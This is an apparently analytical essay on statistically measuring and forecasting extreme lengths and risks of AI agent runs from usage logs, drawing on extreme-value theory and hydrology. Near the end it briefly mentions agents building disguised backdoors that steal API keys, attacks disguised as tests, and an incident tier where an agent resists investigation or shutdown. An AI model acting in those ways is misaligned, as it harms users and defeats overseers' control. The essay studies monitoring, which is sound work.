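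The study also compared sessions after adjusting for the kind of work, the task's estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. After these adjustments, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more, compared with about 140% more without the adjustments. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the gap comes from the tasks that experts bring and the models they use.

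In the same study, about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, one in 270 averaged more than 200, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. These figures imply a ξ of about 0.41 between the first two thresholds and 0.43 between the last two. With a ξ of 0.42, doubling a group's share of sessions would multiply an extreme action count by 1.34, compared with 1.74 for run lengths, so extreme action counts may be less sensitive to a changing mix of users. But session averages smooth out single long turns, so the tail for individual turns could be heavier.

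The tasks also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying it and running pipelines, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%.

The shift's effect on extreme run lengths depends on which kind of work produces the long runs, and Anthropic doesn't publish run lengths by kind of work. The shift would raise the 99.9th percentile by 74% if every very long run came from writing and data analysis, raise it by 38% if they all came from operating software, and lower it by 36% if they all came from fixing code. These figures assume that ξ = 0.8 and that turns followed the same shares as sessions. Operating software seems the most likely source, since pipelines and deployments involve a lot of waiting, but that is a guess. Only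 part of the shift can have happened by early January, when the tail peaked.

Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and a change in the mix of tasks may have affected the average. The average session's estimated value rose by 27% over the seven months, but the increase was about 43% for building tasks, 34% for operating tasks and 32% for fixing tasks. Either the value of other kinds of work rose by much less, or the mix shifted towards cheaper work and held the average down.

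In OpenAI's data on Codex, the 99th percentile of daily agent runtime grew by nearly 88% among OpenAI staff in the spring of 2026, much faster than among individual users or outside organizations. The number of weekly active users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, with the fastest growth outside the original audience of software developers. Johnston and colleagues were right to keep the three groups separate, because a single percentile for all users could have fallen even while each group's own percentile rose. In the heavy-user example, the overall percentile would drop by 14% if the heavy users' long runs became 50% longer while their share of turns halved.

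The mix of users also changed inside each population. OpenAI's staff are the closest to a fixed group, but Codex was spreading quickly within the company. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of staff's AI-generated text rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month. Newcomers from those departments were more likely to lower the 99th percentile than to raise it, so a change in mix does not easily explain the 88% growth. The growth probably reflects heavy users running more agents, running them for longer, or both. OpenAI was also running Codex training sessions and placed no limits on staff usage, so growth like this may not occur elsewhere.

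Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual users sent. The share of users who sent at least one task of an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For tasks of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These shares rise when people send more prompts, even if the prompts are no harder. If every user sent the same number of prompts and every prompt had the same fixed chance of being a task of the given length, prompts per user would have had to rise 2.8 times to explain the first increase and 14 times to explain the second. A single rise in volume can't explain both, so the mix of tasks must have shifted towards the longest ones. The figures don't show whether existing users became more ambitious or more ambitious users joined.

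### Following the same people

The most direct way to remove the effect of new users is to leave them out. An analyst can calculate the 99.9th percentile each week using only turns from people who were active in September. If this cohort's percentile had held steady after mid-January while the overall figure fell, dilution by new users would be the likely cause. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to productivity in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

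Cohorts shrink over time, and the people who leave usually differ from those who stay. Suppose a tenth of a cohort are heavy users and everyone makes the same number of turns. If half of the light users quit by January and all the heavy users stay, the heavy users' share rises from 10% to 18%. With ξ = 0.8, the 99.9th percentile would rise from 25 to 40 minutes even if no one changed their behaviour. Restricting the cohort to people who were active at both ends of the period avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to people who kept using the product.

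Comparing users by experience at a single date is weaker still. Anthropic's finding that experienced users choose full auto-approval more often covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The study appeared on February 18, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many of them may have wanted to let the agent run freely from the start. In its March report, Anthropic raises the same concern about long-standing users of Claude in general, who are self-selected and found the product useful enough to stay. Their conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often than other users'. Comparing people within the same narrow tasks reduced the gap to about three points, and adding controls for model, type of use and country raised it to four, but such controls can't remove differences that the log doesn't record.

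As a September cohort moves towards January, its members gain experience while new models come out and the holidays arrive, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Comparing it with a November cohort can help, because that cohort reaches January with less experience. But the calendar date is always the sign-up date plus the time since sign-up, so no regression can separate steady trends in all three. A cohort may also be too small to estimate the tail precisely. If it makes 100,000 turns a week, 100 of them lie above the 99.9th percentile, and with a design effect of ten, the standard error is 25%.

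### Reweighting to a constant population

Reweighting keeps every user but gives each group the share of turns it had at the start. In the heavy-user example, the heavy users' share rose from 5% to 10%, so each of their later turns counts as half a turn, and each later turn by other users counts as 95/90, or about 1.06. The reweighted 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes again, which is correct because nobody's runs got longer.

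Reweighting can hide a real change in behaviour if users can move between the groups as their behaviour changes. If heavy users were defined as those who start long runs, a person whose habits changed would move into that group, and reweighting would cancel the change. Grouping by experience causes a subtler version of this problem. With groups of "fewer than 50 sessions" and "50 or more", someone who learns to trust the agent over many sessions moves from the first to the second, and reweighting removes the growth in trust together with the effect of newcomers. Groups based on facts that don't change, such as the month of sign-up or the first week's usage, avoid this.

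Reweighting also depends on having enough turns in every group. If a group's share falls from 5% to 0.5%, each of its remaining turns counts as ten, and a few long runs can determine the result. Reweighting can't adjust for a group that didn't exist at the start, such as people who came for a newly released desktop app. The result could also depend on whether September's or January's shares are used as the standard, so both results are worth reporting.

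### Counting runs above a fixed length

A company can fix a length, such as 25 minutes, and report the share of turns that exceed it, instead of tracking a percentile. If ξ is 0.8, a rise in the 99.9th percentile from 25 minutes to 45 means that turns longer than 25 minutes went from one in 1,000 to about one in 480.

The advantage is that counts add up across groups. The change in the overall share of long turns divides exactly into two parts:

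change = Σ (change in group's share × its average rate) + Σ (group's average share × change in its rate)

The averages are of the values at the start and end dates. Demographers divide changes in death rates the same way, to separate the effect of an ageing population from that of worsening health. Suppose heavy users' share of turns rises from 5% to 8%, and the share of their turns longer than 25 minutes rises from 2% to 3%. Their long turns then rise from 0.10% to 0.24% of all turns. Of that 0.14-point increase, 0.075 points come from the change in mix and 0.065 from the change in behaviour. A change in a percentile can't be divided as simply.

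The raw number of long turns is useful too. Suppose a product has a million turns a week, 1,000 of them over 45 minutes, and new users add another million short turns a week. The 99.9th percentile falls from 45 minutes to 26, but there are still 1,000 turns a week over 45 minutes, so the fall should not reassure anyone concerned about unattended agents. The raw number also rises with the volume of use, so a company studying habits should count long turns per person in a fixed cohort.

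After a model becomes twice as fast, a 25-minute run may contain twice as much work, so the number of runs above a fixed length can stop measuring the same thing. Counting runs above 25 minutes also hides any change among the longest runs, because a 30-minute run and a 10-hour run count the same. Reporting counts for two or three lengths, such as 25 minutes, one hour and four hours, takes little extra effort and would show most of these changes, although few runs will exceed four hours in any one week.

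### Tail models with covariates

A GPD can also describe a changing tail if its parameters depend on covariates, meaning recorded facts such as the date, the model or the kind of user. Davison and Smith developed this approach in 1990, using linear trends in the scale and shape. For agent logs, the scale could be

ln σ = a + b × week + c × (1 if the user signed up before September, otherwise 0)

The logarithm keeps σ positive. The shape ξ can have a similar equation, and so can ζ_u, the share of turns that pass the threshold. Maximum likelihood estimates all the coefficients together.

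In the heavy-user example, with the threshold fixed at 25 minutes, ζ_u doubles while the distribution of excesses over 25 minutes stays the same. An analyst who let σ and ξ vary but left out the equation for ζ_u, treating it as constant, would miss the entire rise. If the threshold were instead each week's 99.9th percentile, ζ_u could not change, and the rise would appear as an increase in σ.

Changes in frequency are much easier to measure than changes in shape. Suppose the logs cover 14 weeks, with a million turns and 1,000 exceedances each week, and the design effect is ten. If ξ is about 0.8 and the weekly estimates are independent, a straight-line trend gives the total change in ξ to within about ±0.3. ξ could therefore rise from 0.8 to nearly 1.1, where the tail's mean is infinite, without the trend clearly showing it. Under the same assumptions, the doubling in the frequency of long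 turns would be more than eight standard errors from zero. With only months of data, it is usually sensible to hold ξ constant over time and let the frequency vary.

Earlier methods for modelling changes in how often extremes occur allowed only one covariate, usually time or location. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (2026) allows many at once, combining them in a weighted sum as ordinary regression does, and provides tests of whether each one affects that frequency. An analyst could include sign-up month, company, kind of task and model together. But the coefficients describe associations, and 14 weeks contain one holiday season and very few model releases. If heavy users, a new model and the holidays all arrived in the same weeks, no regression could reliably separate their contributions to the rise.

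### Testing for a change in tail frequency

*Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes* (Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou, 2016) allows for a trend without specifying its form. It assumes that the tails at different times are proportional, so very long runs can become more or less frequent but ξ stays the same. A function c(s), which averages 1 over the log, gives the relative frequency of very long runs at each point s between 0 (the start) and 1 (the end).

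The test for whether c is constant uses the k longest runs in the whole log. Ĉ(s) is the fraction of these runs that fall in the first fraction s of the log. If c is constant, about half of the longest runs should fall in the first half. The test statistic is the largest gap between Ĉ(s) and s, multiplied by √k. If the runs are independent, a value above about 1.36 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. For agent logs, s should measure position by number of turns rather than by date, because otherwise a growing user base will look like a growing tail.

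If the frequency of long runs doubles steadily from the start of the log to the end, the largest gap is 1/12. The test statistic then reaches 1.36 with about 270 independent long runs, or 2,700 with a design effect of ten. Anthropic would have far more than 2,700 long runs over three months if it logs a million turns a week. SWE-chat has only about 158 Claude Code turns above its 99.9th percentile, so the test would probably miss a steady doubling there. The "fluctuating" tail in that dataset is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed.

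Zhou's 2016 slides, also titled *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*, report simulations with 5,000 records each. When the frequency of extremes tripled over the sample, the test detected the change in 998 of 1,000 simulations. When the frequency tripled by the midpoint and then fell back, similar to the smaller rise and fall in Anthropic's tail, the test detected the change in 838. A related test that averages the squared gaps detected it in 921.

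Zhou also describes a check on the assumption of a constant ξ. It divides the log into blocks with equal numbers of extremes, applies the Hill estimator to each, and tests whether the estimates differ by more than chance. For daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1988 to 2012, they differed too much, so the main test was not valid. For 1988 to 2007, ξ appeared constant, and the main test strongly rejected a constant frequency. That result used about 5,000 trading days, covering both ordinary and turbulent years. No agent log yet covers such a span.

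These critical values are too low when long runs cluster. *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* (Bücher and Jennessen, 2022) shows that dependence changes the variance of the estimate of c but does not bias it, and takes the critical values from a bootstrap instead. The method requires the dependence to fade as records get further apart. A developer who runs overnight jobs from September to January violates that condition, so resampling whole users would be safer for agent logs.

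Even a valid rejection shows only that long runs became more or less frequent. In a power-law tail, c doubles if the heavy users' share doubles or if their runs become 1.74 times as long. To find out whether behaviour changed, the analyst would have to run the test on a fixed cohort or on reweighted data.

### When the logging changes

Changes in measurement are common in published series. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of June 2026 sampled data at a higher rate than earlier editions and introduced a new classifier for the output of conversations. These improvements make comparisons with earlier editions less reliable. Running the old and new methods on the same few weeks of data would show how much of any change comes from the method.

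A changing cut-off is harder to notice. Suppose a product's spending limits used to stop 60% of the runs that would otherwise have lasted an hour, and the company relaxes them so that they stop only 20%. The share of these runs that reach an hour doubles from 40% to 80%, so the log shows twice as many hour-long runs, although users are asking for the same work. In *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes*, Bladt and Henningsen (2026) prove more generally that the observed frequency of extremes follows the product of two trends, one in the real run lengths and one in the cut-offs. The two trends cannot be separated using the recorded lengths alone.

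One remedy is to calculate a Kaplan–Meier estimate within a moving window of time and compare the estimated share of very long runs in each window with the share at a reference date. A single Kaplan–Meier curve for the whole period wouldn't work, because it gives more weight to periods in which fewer runs were cut off. The comparison gives the relative change in the frequency of very long runs, but not the frequency itself. The method has been applied to French insurance claims, where recent claims are often still unsettled, much as recent agent runs may still be in progress when a company exports its logs.

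The method needs a record of which runs ended early, and human interruptions can bias its results, as they can any Kaplan–Meier estimate. This bias may change over time, because users interrupt more often as they gain experience. The method can't correct for runs that leave the dataset altogether. Anthropic's June study excludes sessions in which a script runs Claude Code without a conversation, which it reports are a substantial share of activity. If heavy users move their overnight jobs from interactive sessions to scripts, the interactive tail will get shorter while those users are giving their agents more independence.

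## Return levels and forecasts of the longest run

A company that sets a time limit for its agents may want to know how long the longest runs will be next month. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they choose the height of a dike, and their usual tool is the return level. For N runs, the return level x_N is the length that one run will exceed on average. Setting 1 − p to 1/N in the percentile formula for the GPD gives

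x_N = u + (σ/ξ)[(Nζ_u)^ξ − 1]

As before, u is the threshold, ζ_u is the share of runs that pass it, and σ and ξ are the scale and shape of the fitted tail. The 99.9th percentile is the return level for 1,000 runs. In a forecast, N is the number of runs expected in a period, so a week's return level depends on how much people use the product that week.

### The return level and the longest run

Suppose a product logs N = 100,000 turns a week, of which 200 last longer than 15 minutes, with σ = 12 minutes and ξ = 0.5. The return level for one week, x_N, is 5.5 hours. Each turn has a 1/N chance of exceeding x_N. If turns are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to e^(−1), or 37%, when N is large. The longest turn of the week therefore has about a 63% chance of exceeding 5.5 hours.

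| Quantity for one week | Length |
|---|---|
| Return level (63% chance of a longer run) | 5.5 h |
| Median of the longest run (50% chance) | 6.6 h |
| Average of the longest run | 9.9 h |
| Level with a 5% chance of a longer run | 25 h |

The average is high because an occasional week has an extremely long run. If ξ were 1 or more, the average would be infinite, although the return level would still be finite. None of the four figures is a worst case, because a tail with positive ξ has no upper limit. Any limit has to come from the product or the machine it runs on.

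Clustering lowers the 63% chance. If runs above the return level always occur in groups of three, the chance of seeing any in a given week is 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28%.

Baez and colleagues forecast a return level of 43 for software testing, which they describe as the "expected maximum value" for a future period, but the observed maximum was 84. Their interval of 36 to 50 covers uncertainty about the return level, while the maximum varies much more. Doubling the number of tests raised their return level by 7, which implies a scale of about 10 for their exponential tail. Even if that model had been exactly right, the maximum would have had a 2.5% chance of exceeding about 80. The observed 84 is therefore weaker evidence against the model than the published interval suggests.

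### More runs produce longer records

Far into a heavy tail, the return level for a fixed period grows roughly in proportion to N^ξ, where N is the number of runs in that period. If ξ = 0.8 and the number of runs grows fivefold, the return level rises by a factor of 5^0.8, or about 3.6, even if the distribution of run lengths hasn't changed.

For example, suppose the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes and the tail above it is a power law with ξ = 0.8. The weekly return level is 30 hours at 100,000 runs a week and four and a half days at 500,000, even though the 99.9th percentile stays the same. The same increase in volume would raise the return level by a factor of 2.4 if ξ were 0.54, and by only 19 minutes if the tail were exponential with a scale of 12 minutes.

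Weekly Codex users rose fivefold in early 2026. If the new users had worked just like existing ones, this growth would have made the longest run in a typical week several times longer, without anyone giving an agent more independence.

Growth in use also makes new records more common. If runs are independent and the distribution of their lengths doesn't change, the chance that the latest week contains the longest run so far equals that week's share of all runs so far. After 22 weeks of constant use, this chance is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. If use grows by a constant percentage each week and reaches five times its starting level over those 22 weeks, the chance is 9%.

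An analyst comparing habits over time should keep N fixed, for instance by reporting the level for 100,000 runs in both January and June. Someone managing the consequences of long runs needs the level for the actual number of runs, because more runs produce more long ones.

### Users with at least one long task

OpenAI's most striking figure on long tasks also depends on exposure. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one task of more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026, an increase of about twelvefold. In their abstract, Johnston and colleagues describe the increase since the start of the year as nearly tenfold.

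Suppose 1% of all requests are for tasks that long. A user who sends three requests in a month has a 3% chance of sending at least one long request (1 − 0.99³), and a user who sends 30 has a 26% chance. Ten times as many requests would therefore produce nearly the whole increase, even if the share of long requests stayed at 1%.

The paper doesn't report the number of requests per user, so readers can't check this directly. Thirty requests a month is modest for a regular user. The 43 developers in *TraceLab* averaged about 90, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. But heavy use doesn't show that use grew tenfold in five months.

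If every user's volume rose by the same factor and nothing else changed, the share of users with at least one long request could not rise by more than that factor. Volume would therefore need to have risen at least twelvefold to explain the growth in that share on its own. A fifteenfold increase would explain both this growth and the growth in tasks of an hour or more if about 30% of users never send tasks that long. No single increase could explain both in the earlier calculation, which assumed identical users. An increase that large seems unlikely, and a combination of more requests and a larger proportion of long ones is more plausible. If requests per user had tripled, the proportion of requests over eight hours would still have had to rise more than fourfold.

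Johnston and colleagues found that the first turn of a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. Users who split the same number of turns into more threads will therefore send more long requests.

The task lengths are also estimates. A small language model, GPT-5 mini, read each conversation and estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need, excluding waiting, approvals and builds. The researchers tested it on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and were generally longer. This shows that the model can distinguish short problems from long ones, but contest problems rarely take anyone eight hours, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy at that threshold. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional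 rather than exact".

In an "at least one" measure, the chance of wrongly counting a user rises with the number of requests they send. If the model wrongly put one request in 200 above eight hours, it would miscount 14% of users who sent 30 requests and no long tasks. The sample also covers only 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and the data for February and March are partial. People probably handed Codex longer tasks by May, but the tenfold figure overstates the change in a typical request if they also sent more requests. Reporting the monthly share of requests above eight hours would remove the effect of volume. Neither measure shows how long the agent ran, since it may finish eight hours of human work in minutes.

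### Levels for a period when the tail is changing

If run lengths are changing, a return level based on today's distribution may be wrong by next month. Let n_t be the number of runs expected in week t, and S_t(x) the share of them that last longer than x. The expected number of runs longer than x is the sum of n_t S_t(x) over the weeks in the forecast period. Choosing the x for which this sum is 1 extends the return level to a changing distribution.

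Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, point out that this choice always leaves a chance of about 63% that something exceeds the level during the period. That is far too high for a dike. They propose stating the period and the acceptable probability p, and then finding the level that the period's maximum has a probability p of exceeding. For independent runs, this design life level is the x that solves

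Σ n_t S_t(x) = −ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.051. The formula accounts for both growing use, through n_t, and changing behaviour, through S_t.

In their made-up example, the location and scale of a river's yearly maximum both grow by 0.2% of their starting value each year. The river then has a 5% chance of rising above 11.5 metres at least once between 2015 and 2064. If the climate stayed as it was in 2015, the level with that chance would be 10.9 metres. They also show why the average wait for a flood is a poor guide when conditions are changing. The average wait for a flood above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the trend continues and 788 years if it stops in 2064, although the risk up to 2064 is the same in both cases.

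The next table applies the method to a product with 10,000 turns a week over the next 13 weeks. It assumes independent turns, a current 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes and a power-law tail. In the rows with drift, all long runs lengthen by 4.3% a week, the average weekly rise in Anthropic's series between late September and early January.

| Assumption | Level one run exceeds on average | Level with a 5% chance of a longer run |
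|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.54, no drift | 10 h | 2.2 days |
| ξ = 0.54, drift | 14 h | 3.0 days |
| ξ = 0.8, no drift | 37 h | 16.5 days |
| ξ = 0.8, drift | 50 h | 22.5 days |

Over one quarter, drift raises the return levels by a little over a third, while the choice of ξ changes them by a factor of three to eight. The formula can also give impossible answers. For a product with a million turns a week and ξ = 0.8, it gives a 5% chance of a run of nearly two years or longer within a 13-week period. The power law must fail well before runs get that long.

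### Hydrology's dispute over trends

Drift matters more over longer periods, so forecasters then have to decide whether to extend a trend. Hydrologists have argued about this since 2008, when a group led by P. C. D. Milly declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead", meaning water planners could no longer assume an unchanging climate.

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) defend the claim that stationarity is dead in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*. They argue that warming must affect rainfall, snow and runoff, and that dams and drains last for decades. Natural variation may hide a real trend, so failing to detect one is weak evidence that none exists. They accept that adding a trend to a model adds parameters and makes its estimates less precise, but argue that the difficulty of quantifying climate change doesn't justify ignoring it. They also acknowledge that past records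 alone can't identify the trend and that nobody has found a suitable replacement for stationarity.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, would include a trend only when its cause is known and measured, such as the growing share of a river basin that is built over. Without that information, they would treat the unknown changes as random and use a stationary model. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, add that a model with a trend assumes the trend will continue throughout the forecast period. A trend chosen only because it fitted past data can add uncertainty without improving the forecast.

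Statistical tests may not settle whether a trend exists. Wet years tend to follow wet years, which can look like a trend in a short record. *Untenable nonstationarity* (2018) examined 250 US rivers with little human disturbance and found that estimating this persistence from daily records could greatly change the test results.

Both sides want an explanation for the trend from outside the data, but they disagree mainly about whether climate science is good enough to provide one. They also disagree partly about what counts as nonstationary. Critics would allow for wider uncertainty in the future, and Milly and colleagues reply that a distribution whose spread grows over time is itself nonstationary.

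The most useful evidence comes from forecasts. *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* used the first half of 1,250 US flood records to predict the second half. Forecasts that assumed no change did best overall, and extending a fitted trend was rarely the best option. Where people had physically altered the river basin, fitting a trend to the first half and assuming no change from its final value did much better than either method. *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* used 84 US river gauges with over a century of data each. Splitting a record where its level had shifted improved estimates at some sites, depending on the region and on how disturbed the river was.

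Agent use resembles an altered river basin more than an untouched one, because companies keep changing the product and gaining users. The third method, which estimates where the tail is now and assumes it stays there, is therefore a sensible default. The forecast can still include known future changes. A company knows if it plans to relax a time limit, and it may have a good estimate of next month's number of runs. But it has no similar basis for assuming that users will trust agents 4% more every week.

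### Intervals for an extrapolated level

A forecast also needs an interval. Rootzén and Katz use the delta method, which treats the level as a straight-line function of the estimated parameters near their best values. From 75 years of rainfall data at Manjimup in Western Australia, they estimated a 5% level of 121 millimetres for 2011–2060, with a standard error of 36 millimetres.

The delta method gives a symmetric interval, which works poorly for heavy tails. Suppose a log has 40 independent runs above 45 minutes, and fitting a pure power law to them gives an estimate of 0.8 for ξ. The estimated length that only 1 in 100 of these runs would exceed is 45 × 100^0.8 minutes, or about 30 hours. The delta method's 95% interval for that length runs from below zero to 64 hours.

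A profile-likelihood interval avoids this problem. For each candidate return level, the analyst finds the values of the remaining parameters that make the data most likely. The 95% interval contains every return level whose resulting log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. In the example, the interval runs from 12 hours to about five days, extending much further above the estimate than below it.

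Like the delta method, this assumes that runs are independent. Dividing the log-likelihood by the design effect roughly corrects for users who produce many long runs. Neither interval accounts for the power law being wrong or behaviour changing. Both intervals are for the return level, and the longest run will vary around it.

### Checking forecasts against later logs

Backtesting means making a forecast from the earlier part of a log and comparing it with the later part, as the study of 1,250 flood records did. Banks do this routinely. For example, a bank may forecast the daily loss it expects to exceed on 1% of trading days, about 2.5 days a year, and then count the days when its loss exceeds that amount.

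Paul Kupiec published a standard test for such counts in 1995. It compares the likelihood of the observed count at the forecast rate with its likelihood at the best-fitting rate, and rejects the forecast if twice the difference in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84. Suppose a company with 10,000 turns a week forecasts its 99.99th percentile for the next 13 weeks. Of 130,000 turns, 13 should exceed the forecast, and any count from 7 to 20 passes. With a design effect of three, the passing range widens to 3 to 27, so the test would detect only large errors.

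The number of exceedances can also match the forecast when their timing does not. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks whether an exceedance is more likely just after another one. In agent logs, failing this test could mean that the tail drifted during the period or that one developer had a busy week, so the analyst should check which users produced the exceedances.

Forecasts of the most extreme runs are almost impossible to test this way. A level with a 5% chance of being passed each quarter is expected to be passed only once in five years. It is more practical to test less extreme percentiles from the same fitted tail, although success there doesn't prove that the tail keeps its shape further out.

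A single backtest on Anthropic's series can be misleading, and even two forecasts from one product can't show whether it is better to extend a straight line or assume no change. The Decoder describes the curve as rising steadily from September, so it was probably near 35 minutes in mid-November. A straight line drawn then would have predicted early January's 45 minutes well, while a forecast of no change would have been ten minutes too low. Extended to mid-February, the same line gives about 54 minutes. Anthropic's figure is about 42, so a forecast of no change from early January would have been much closer.

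### How far ahead a few months of logs can reach

Rootzén and Katz warn that different trends can look almost the same in past data and then diverge. If a value grows from 25 minutes to 45 over 14 weeks, a linear trend and a constant-percentage trend between those points never differ by more than about a minute and a half. A year later, the linear trend reaches about two hours and the constant-percentage trend reaches nearly seven.

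The speed of past changes roughly shows how far ahead a forecast is useful. Suppose the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes and could rise or fall by up to 4.3% a week. After four weeks, it would be between 38 and 53 minutes. After 13 weeks, the range would be 26 to 78 minutes, and after a year, it would be five minutes to nearly seven hours. These ranges are scenarios rather than confidence intervals, and a change in the product could move the tail faster.

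A few months of logs can therefore be used to forecast the 99.9th percentile about a month ahead, provided the company has enough turns to measure it well. For a quarter ahead, a range of scenarios reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, and for a year ahead the logs are of very little use. Forecasts of the longest run are less reliable at every horizon because they also depend on ξ.

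Short forecasts are less of a problem for agents than for dikes. A dike's builders have to choose a height that will last for decades, but a software company can change a time limit in a day and recalculate its return levels every week. Rootzén and Katz recommend updating risk estimates regularly, and note that yearly levels suit risks that people manage continuously, such as the water level behind a dam.

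## Extreme risk in usage logs

Risk has no standard unit, unlike duration, where a two-hour run is twice as long as a one-hour run measured on the same clock. An agent might delete a project's files, email the wrong client or pay the wrong supplier, and someone has to judge how those harms compare. That judgment often depends on facts missing from the log, such as whether the files had a backup.

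A risk score turns that judgement into a number, but unlike with lengths of time, nobody knows whether a call that scores 8 is twice as risky as one that scores 4. The shape of a tail fitted to risk scores therefore depends partly on how someone chose to label the scale. Suppose an analyst relabelled an open-ended scale so that each extra point on the old scale multiplied the new score by ten. The calls would stay in the same order, so the same ones would lie above the 99.9th percentile. But an exponential tail would become a power law, and the shape parameter ξ would change from zero to a positive number.

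### Anthropic's scores for tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study used Claude to score 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from its public API, for risk and autonomy on scales of 1 to 10. The risk scale ran from actions that would have no consequences if they went wrong to those that could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale ran from agents that appeared to be following explicit instructions to those that appeared to be operating independently. The researchers set no strict criteria for each level, which let Claude consider factors they hadn't anticipated, but they advise using the scores to compare actions rather than interpreting any one score in absolute terms.

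They then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each one.

| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
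| Checking whether systems are running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The vast majority of calls were low-risk. About 73% appeared to have a person involved, though this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. These were not necessarily severe, since even a harmless email to a customer can't be unsent.

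Anthropic expects many of the riskiest clusters to be evaluations, which are tests of how an agent behaves, and the backdoor cluster looks like one. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. The top of the risk ranking may therefore mostly reflect security testing. If testers ran twice as many tests next month, extreme risk would appear to rise even though the danger hadn't changed. Removing every call that looks like a test could also remove real attacks, because an attacker can describe an attack as a test.

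### How the tail disappears

A scale that stops at 10 can't rank harms that all score 10. An agent that exposes one patient's records and an agent that exposes a million patients' records could both get that score. A GPD fitted to such scores would tend to have a negative ξ, which implies an upper limit, but that limit would result from the scale's maximum rather than from any limit on the harm.

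*Documented AI Agent Incidents* instead grades severity in four tiers, according to the oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the incident. In the top tier, an agent resists a human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A model then ranks the incidents within each tier. Tiers defined this way are probably easier to apply consistently than a general sense of risk, but they measure how hard the agent was to control, and an agent that is easy to control can still do a lot of damage. For some harms, a company could measure severity in natural units, such as money lost or the number of people whose data leaked, and fit a separate tail to each.

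Averaging within clusters hides individual calls. The system-check cluster has an average risk of 1.1. The lowest possible score is 1, so up to one call in 90 could have scored 10 without raising the average above 1.1. System checks probably contain no such calls, but the average can't rule them out. Publishing the number of calls in each cluster that scored 8 or more would solve this problem.

To protect privacy, Anthropic excludes clusters with too few customers or too few distinct tool calls, so a task that only a few customers perform doesn't appear in the results. Suppose two companies use agents to operate valves in chemical plants. A published description of that work could identify them, but excluding it removes the kind of unusual, high-stakes use that a study of extremes is meant to find. An AI company could limit this loss by publishing the total number of high-scoring calls across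 all customers, including calls in excluded clusters, without describing what the calls did.

### Why most flagged calls are false alarms

Even if a company publishes a count of severe calls, the scoring model's false positives can far outnumber the truly severe calls in that count. Suppose a log holds a million calls, of which 100 are severe. A classifier that catches 90% of the severe calls (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others (its false-positive rate) would flag 90 severe calls and about 1,000 others.

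| | Severe calls | Other calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |

Only about 8% of the flagged calls are severe, although the classifier is right about 99.9% of the time. The number of flags is also a poor indicator of changes in the number of severe calls. If severe calls doubled to 200, flags would rise only from 1,090 to 1,180. An increase in the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11% would raise flags to 1,190 even if the number of severe calls stayed the same.

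Pinterest has this problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. By contrast, missing 10% of violations lowers the count by only 10%. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

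A false-positive rate as low as 0.1% is hard to confirm. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model judges and human annotators scored the severity of AI models' reasoning and answers on a five-point scale. The judges' scores correlated with the humans' at about 0.8, slightly more strongly than the humans' scores correlated with each other. This is good evidence that models can grade severity about as consistently as people, but the comparison used only 80 examples. A judge that raised no false alarms in 80 harmless examples could still have a false-positive rate of almost 4%, or nearly 40,000 false alarms in a million calls.

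Agreement also depends on what the judges have to assess. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) measured agreement among three model judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.71 on dosage statements, which are easy to spot by their specific wording, but 0.19 on high-alert medication, which requires clinical judgement. It was 0.48 on overall risk. An agent's riskiest actions are probably more like the medication category, since their consequences depend on context.

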